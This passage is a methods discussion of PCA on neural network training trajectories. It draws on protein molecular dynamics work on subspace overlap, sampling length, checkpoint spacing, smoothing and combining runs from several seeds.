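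One is to compare the run with simulated walks that have the same step sizes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did something similar for the weights of a linear model trained on artificial data. They measured how quickly its updates shrank, then simulated a random walk with the same decay, and the two sets of PCA plots looked very similar. For a transformer's outputs, the test could work like this:

1. Calculate the change in all the recorded outputs from each checkpoint to the next.
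2. Flip the sign of each change at random. This keeps its size and the pattern of outputs that move together, but removes any consistent direction.
3. Add up the flipped changes to make an artificial path, then apply the same PCA, smoothing and search for turns or forms.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often an artificial path has a turn at least as sharp, or a form at least as exact, as the real one.

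If artificial paths often produce such features, the plot is not evidence of a stage. If they almost never do, independent random steps are an unlikely explanation, but learning could still be smooth and have no stages.

The researcher also needs to check how far each path ends from its start. With 400 changes of length one, a random walk typically ends about 20 units away, while a straight path ends 400 units away. If the outputs mostly jitter around a slowly moving average, the real path may end only a few units from its start, and the artificial walks will end much too far away. Using wider gaps between checkpoints, or averaging neighbouring checkpoints before the first step, would reduce this problem.

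The other test is to cut the run and repeat PCA on each part. Lorch had already asked how the components depend on the segment of training analysed. With equal random steps, the turn always comes in the middle of the segment, so keeping only the first half of a 50,000-step run would move it from step 25,000 to step 12,500. In the walk with shrinking steps, the same cut would move the turn from 26% to 18% of the way through the original run. In the two-stage example, the turn stays at the switch as long as the segment includes some training before and after it.

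In ResNet-50, the middle segment produced a parabola even though it covered only 1% of training and the researchers had chosen its boundaries in advance. A new stage is very unlikely to have begun right at the centre of that segment.

For the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, one could end the analysis at step 25,000, 35,000 or 50,000 and see whether the feature near step 17,700 stays there. A single endpoint would not be enough, because if the run ended at step 35,000, an equal-step random walk would turn at the midpoint, step 17,500, very close to the observed feature. Moving the start of the segment as well would make such a coincidence easier to detect.

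A turn that moves with the segment is good evidence that nothing special happened at that step. It doesn't prove that the motion is random, because a network learning smoothly along a gentle curve would behave in much the same way. A turn that stays at the same step is evidence that something happened there, although the cause could be a change in the training settings, such as a drop in the learning rate.

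Repeated runs can help with both problems. On a fixed set of inputs, independent random walks from different seeds would move in different directions, so combining the runs should weaken their accidental components, as it did for proteins. Runs with the same training settings but a different architecture or dataset can test whether the settings caused the turn. Two of the transformer studies already include such comparisons, one with Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models and the other with Carroll and colleagues' networks for shorter and longer lists of rules. Diffusion would not explain why only some of the networks in each study turned, or why, in the regression experiments, a loss measured on separate data changed direction at about the same time.

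## How much of the path has to be sampled, and how evenly

Repeated runs also help show whether the components would be the same if a run were longer or started again. Protein researchers argued about this in the mid-1990s, when most simulations lasted less than a nanosecond.

### The dispute over short simulations

In 1995 Clarage and colleagues compared the two halves of a short simulation of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, and concluded that a few hundred picoseconds were not enough for its motions to reach equilibrium. A year later Balsera and colleagues split a 470-picosecond simulation of actin, a protein of 375 amino acids, and found little overlap between the principal components of the two halves. If such poor overlap was typical, the essential subspace found in a 900-picosecond simulation of lysozyme might have reflected whatever the molecule happened to do in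 that time.

De Groot, van Aalten and colleagues (1996), in *The Consistency of Large Concerted Motions in Proteins in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, replied with 13 simulations of one small protein, a 56-amino-acid part of the bacterial protein G. Seven runs in water differed only in the atoms' initial velocities. Four more runs each had one setting changed, such as the temperature or the range of the electrical forces, and two were in a vacuum. One of the seven lasted a nanosecond, and the other 12 runs each contributed 250 picoseconds to the analysis.

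Individual components differed from run to run, but the first ten together spanned a similar space each time. This can happen when two components have almost equal variance. A second run may return the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, so that neither new component matches an old one, although both pairs span the same plane.

Subspace overlap measures this kind of agreement. If u₁ to u_n are the leading components of one run and v₁ to v_n those of another, then

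overlap = √[(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j (u_i · v_j)²]

Protein researchers call this the root mean square inner product. For the rotated pair, each of the four squared inner products is ½. They add up to 2, and dividing by n = 2 gives an overlap of 1.

Unrelated subspaces score above zero by chance. On average, a random vector in D dimensions has a fraction n/D of its squared length in any given n-dimensional subspace, so the chance level is about √(n/D). Lysozyme's alpha carbons have 381 dimensions after fitting, so the chance level for ten components is about √(10/381), or 0.16.

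De Groot and colleagues reported the average before taking the square root. The last column of this table converts their figures:

| Compared with the reference runs | Mean square | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short reference runs, with one another | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| The one-nanosecond run | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Four runs with one changed setting | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Vacuum, reduced charges | 0.48 | 0.69 |
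| Vacuum, full charges | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Chance | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The runs with changed settings agreed with the reference runs about as well as the reference runs agreed with one another. Without the repeated reference runs, a researcher could easily have attributed differences caused by short sampling to the new temperature. The vacuum run with reduced charges also had a normal overlap and stood out only on a second measure, which penalises directions that rank high in one run and low in another.

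The authors argue that each run must be closer to the true subspace than these figures show, because every comparison includes the errors of two runs. If those errors were independent, the mean square for one short run against the true subspace would be about 0.7, since 0.7 × 0.7 is the observed 0.49. By the same reasoning, the nanosecond run would reach about 0.75, a small gain for roughly four times the sampling.

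The errors may not be independent, however. All 13 simulations started from the same crystal structure, so a motion that takes a microsecond to begin would be missing from every one.

### Simulations a thousand times longer

Ten years later Lange and Grubmüller (2006), in *Can Principal Components Yield a Dimension Reduced Description of Protein Dynamics*, could test short simulations against long ones. They used 450 nanoseconds of crambin and 200 nanoseconds of T4 lysozyme. They ran PCA on fragments of each simulation, then measured how much of the movement in the whole simulation lay within a fragment's leading components:

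γ = average over all frames of |P(x)|² / |x|²

Here x is the displacement of a frame from the average structure, and P(x) is the part of x that lies in the fragment's subspace. Unlike subspace overlap, γ gives more weight to directions in which the protein moves further.

Fourteen components computed from one nanosecond of crambin's movement captured 67% of its movement over 450 nanoseconds, which was 86% of what the best 14 components could capture. For T4 lysozyme, a tenth of the components computed from a five-nanosecond fragment captured more than 90% of the movement over 200 nanoseconds.

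Both molecules behind these results moved among at least three groups of shapes, and most simulation fragments shorter than 50 nanoseconds covered only one. The T4 lysozyme fragments, at least those up to 20 nanoseconds long, also described a set of 38 crystal structures about as well as they described the long simulation.

Lange and Grubmüller ran the same test on a random walk of 200,000 steps in 200 dimensions. Fragments captured very little of the whole walk unless they covered more than half of it. The test distinguishes a random walk from the motion of a folded protein better than a plot of the leading scores does, because a random walk keeps turning in new directions while a folded protein keeps using the same ones.

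Individual components still changed considerably from one fragment to another, and the stable subspaces were fairly large. Reconstructing T4 lysozyme structures from only five components could give errors of about 4 ångströms. The transformer studies drew their conclusions from two to four components.

Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from comparing different things. At 500 picoseconds, the leading 50 components of crambin and T4 lysozyme looked about as unsettled as actin's had, but agreement was clearly better at five nanoseconds. Balsera and colleagues were right about short runs of a large protein, but their result did not rule out finding long-lasting subspaces.

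The right measure also depends on what the researcher wants to know. In 2002 Hess proposed comparing whole covariance matrices. Lange and Grubmüller preferred γ because they wanted to know only whether the directions had converged, and Hess's measure also depends on how thoroughly each run has explored the subspace. A researcher estimating how often a protein takes each shape would also need the sampling within the subspace to converge, which takes much longer.

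They suggest that the subspace settles quickly because stiff motions are sampled quickly. Tightly packed atoms go through their whole range of motion many times in a few nanoseconds, so even a short run identifies the directions in which the protein hardly moves. The large motions must lie in the remaining directions. If this explanation is right, there is less reason to expect the subspace to settle early in a training run, where a direction can have little variance without being stiff.

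### The two halves of a training run

A researcher with only one short simulation can estimate γ by comparing its two halves. Lange and Grubmüller took the components from one fragment and calculated γ for the next fragment. This value predicted γ for the whole simulation with a typical error of 0.04. The method works because the protein stays within, or returns to, the same range of shapes, so both halves sample that range.

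The halves of a training run differ by design. In the two-stage example, the outputs move from (0,0) to (1,0) and then to (1,1). The leading components of the two halves are (1,0) and (0,1), so their overlap is zero, even though the run contains no noise and every repeat would give the same path.

A high overlap between the halves would also be hard to interpret, because it would show that the network kept moving along the same directions in this run, but not that it would do so in another.

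A more useful split puts the odd-numbered checkpoints in one set and the even-numbered ones in the other. If the two sets give different components, the checkpoints are too far apart or too few. But both sets come from the same run and share whatever is peculiar to it, so this comparison tests only whether the checkpoints sample that run finely enough.

### Repeating the run with new seeds

Checking whether a path is reproducible requires training the network again with a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The runs are easy to compare in function space, because networks tested on the same inputs share a coordinate system.

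Overlap needs a stricter baseline for training runs than for proteins. With 10,000 recorded outputs, the chance level for three components is √(3/10,000), or 0.017. But two runs that start with similar outputs and learn the same task will share an overall direction from start to finish, whatever happens in between. If the first components match for this reason and the other two are unrelated, the overlap is √(1/3), or 0.58. A researcher could remove the average start-to-finish direction from both runs and compare what remains.

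Hoogland and colleagues have better evidence for the stages of training than for the shape of the path. They trained their language model with one seed and their regression model with five. The regression stages came in the same order in all five runs, and the boundaries between them moved only slightly. The researchers located those boundaries with the local learning coefficient, a separate measure of complexity. A later version of the paper also reports similar stages with different seeds. But they tabulated the forms, the points that the path seems to circle, for only one of the five regression runs.

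The five regression runs also started from identical weights, much as the protein G simulations shared a crystal structure, so they cannot show how much the path depends on where it starts. The runs differed in which rules the networks trained on and in what order.

Carroll and colleagues used a single seed for all 24 of their main runs, but runs with lists of similar length can serve almost as repeats. From 16 to 128 rules, the loss on new rules reached its minimum at a later step with each longer list. Such a steady progression would be unlikely if chance determined when each minimum occurred. The pattern is less regular beyond 128 rules, with the minimum at step 29,700 for 256 rules but at 28,300 for 362.

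Mao and colleagues' image classifiers provide the broadest evidence of reproducible paths. They did not use ordinary PCA, so their result does not directly establish that the components of a transformer's logits would recur.

If the protein results are a guide, individual components will be the least reproducible part. In the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, the second and third components explain fairly similar shares of the variance, so another run might mix them. This would not affect the mathematical definition of a form, which depends only on the three-dimensional space as a whole. It might change the result of the practical check, which looks for a bend in each of three planes, because rotating the axes changes the planes.

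### Early and late checkpoints

PCA averages over the saved states, so saving more of them from one period gives that period more weight. For a protein at equilibrium, equal intervals are justified because the share of frames in which the molecule has a given shape then estimates the probability of that shape. A training run has no such probabilities to estimate, and checkpoints are usually saved more often at the start, which gives early training more weight. In the selection of 27 Pythia checkpoints, the first 0.4% of training would have 41% of the weight.

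Suppose a network trains for 10,000 steps and has two outputs. Output A changes from 0 to 1 at step 50, and output B does the same at step 5,000. Two researchers each save six checkpoints:

| Spacing | Steps saved | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Linear | 0, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |

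With logarithmic spacing, A has a variance of 0.25 and B has a variance of 0.14. With linear spacing, these values are swapped. The covariance is 0.083 in both cases, so the first component always explains 76% of the variance. But A accounts for 78% of that component's squared length with logarithmic spacing, while B accounts for 78% with linear spacing. The researchers would therefore report the same percentage but describe different main directions of learning for the same run.

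One can correct for uneven sampling afterwards by weighting each checkpoint in proportion to the number of steps it represents. One subtracts the weighted mean, then multiplies each centred row by the square root of its weight before the decomposition. This cannot make up for missing checkpoints. The logarithmic schedule has none between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so no weighting could show when B changed.

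Weighting every step equally is not always the right choice. If most of the learning happens in the first thousandth of a run, an equally weighted average mainly describes a network that has almost finished learning. A researcher might instead weight each step by the distance the outputs move or by the fall in the loss. Each choice answers a slightly different question, so it makes sense to try more than one.

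Carroll and colleagues used 2,203 checkpoints, combining a linear series of one every 100 steps with a logarithmic series. About 300 of them, or 14%, fall in the first 1,000 steps, which make up 0.7% of training. They repeated the PCA on each series alone. The logarithmic series gave results similar to those of the combined set, even though two-thirds of the combined set came from the linear series. The linear series gave curves different enough to suggest that other kinds of variation dominate when training is sampled evenly.

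The comparison is slightly flawed because they smoothed the linear curves much less than the others. Still, it shows that the ranking of components in this experiment depends partly on the schedule. Evidence other than PCA also supports the detour through ridge regression, but a component without such support would be more doubtful if it appeared under only one schedule.

### Sharp points and smooth bends

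Too few checkpoints can also distort the shape of a path. If a path follows a smooth semicircle and the plot joins three evenly spaced checkpoints with straight lines, the plot has a single 90-degree turn. With five checkpoints it has three 45-degree turns, and with 101 each turn is only 1.8 degrees.

Hoogland and colleagues think this happened in the plots of Olsson and colleagues, where the path turns sharply as induction heads form. In their own language model, which they checkpointed every ten steps, the path bends smoothly at what they take to be the same event. They add that unevenly spaced checkpoints can create false corners where the gaps are wide.

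This explanation is plausible, especially for the larger models of Olsson and colleagues, which had very few checkpoints. The two studies also recorded different outputs, so the number of checkpoints may not be the only cause. A direct test would be to delete most of the checkpoints from the denser run and see whether its bend turns into a corner. The correction does not affect the evidence that the model changes at this point, but it means that a sharp corner in a sparse plot is no reason to prefer an abrupt change of stage over a gradual one.

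Protein researchers seldom have this problem. They can save frames very often, and what they lack is a long enough simulation.

Smoothing has the opposite effect and turns corners into bends. Suppose one score rises by one unit per step throughout, while another rises at the same rate and then abruptly starts to fall at that rate. The plot of one against the other has a right-angled corner. Averaging with a bell curve whose standard deviation is s steps rounds the corner, and the circle that best fits the new bend has a radius of about 1.25s units. The radius is 125 units when s is 100 and 250 units when s is 200, so the circle's size and centre come from the smoothing rather than the network.

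This matters for the forms because Hoogland and colleagues locate them with such circles. Their unsmoothed plots of the distance to each form are a useful check, but the form's position still comes from the smoothed path. Repeating the search with half and twice the smoothing width would show whether a form stays in place.

Uneven spacing also complicates smoothing, because a smoothing width set as a fixed number of checkpoints covers different lengths of training at different times. In the combined schedule of Carroll and colleagues, 20 consecutive checkpoints span about 20 steps at the start of training and nearly 2,000 at the end. Smoothing could therefore hide a brief late change while leaving an equally brief early one visible.

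### Several runs in one analysis

The protein counterpart of a stacked table of checkpoints is a concatenated trajectory, which joins several simulations end to end. De Groot and colleagues joined their simulations in water this way to show what the main motions looked like. In each of the first six components, a few specific parts of the protein moved together.

If every run contributes equally many states, the combined covariance matrix has two parts:

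total covariance = average covariance within the runs + covariance of the runs' means

Suppose two runs each have a variance of 1 along one direction, and their means lie 4 units apart along another. Each mean is 2 units from the centre, so the separation between them contributes a variance of 4. The first component then explains 80% of the total variance but reflects only the difference between the two runs' means.

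In simulations of the same protein under the same conditions, the means should converge as the runs get longer, so a large gap between them shows that the runs are too short. Networks trained from different seeds may settle permanently on different outputs, so a gap between their means can be a real finding. Reporting the two parts separately would show whether a joint component describes a change during training or a lasting difference between networks.

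Plotting runs on shared axes can also make them look more alike than they are, because the plot leaves out whatever is peculiar to each. A researcher could test for this by adapting Lange and Grubmüller's measure. The researcher would leave out one run, find the leading components of all the others, and calculate how much of the omitted run's movement lies within them. They would then divide this by the amount that the same number of the omitted run's own components would capture. A result near 1 would mean that the other runs' components capture its movement almost as well as its own do. As before, the researcher would need to remove the start-to-finish direction first, since any successful run would share it.

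Carroll and colleagues mention that joint PCA could be applied to runs that differ only in their random seed. Suites such as PolyPythias, which repeats the training of small Pythia language models with several seeds, provide suitable checkpoints, but none of the three transformer studies used such a suite.
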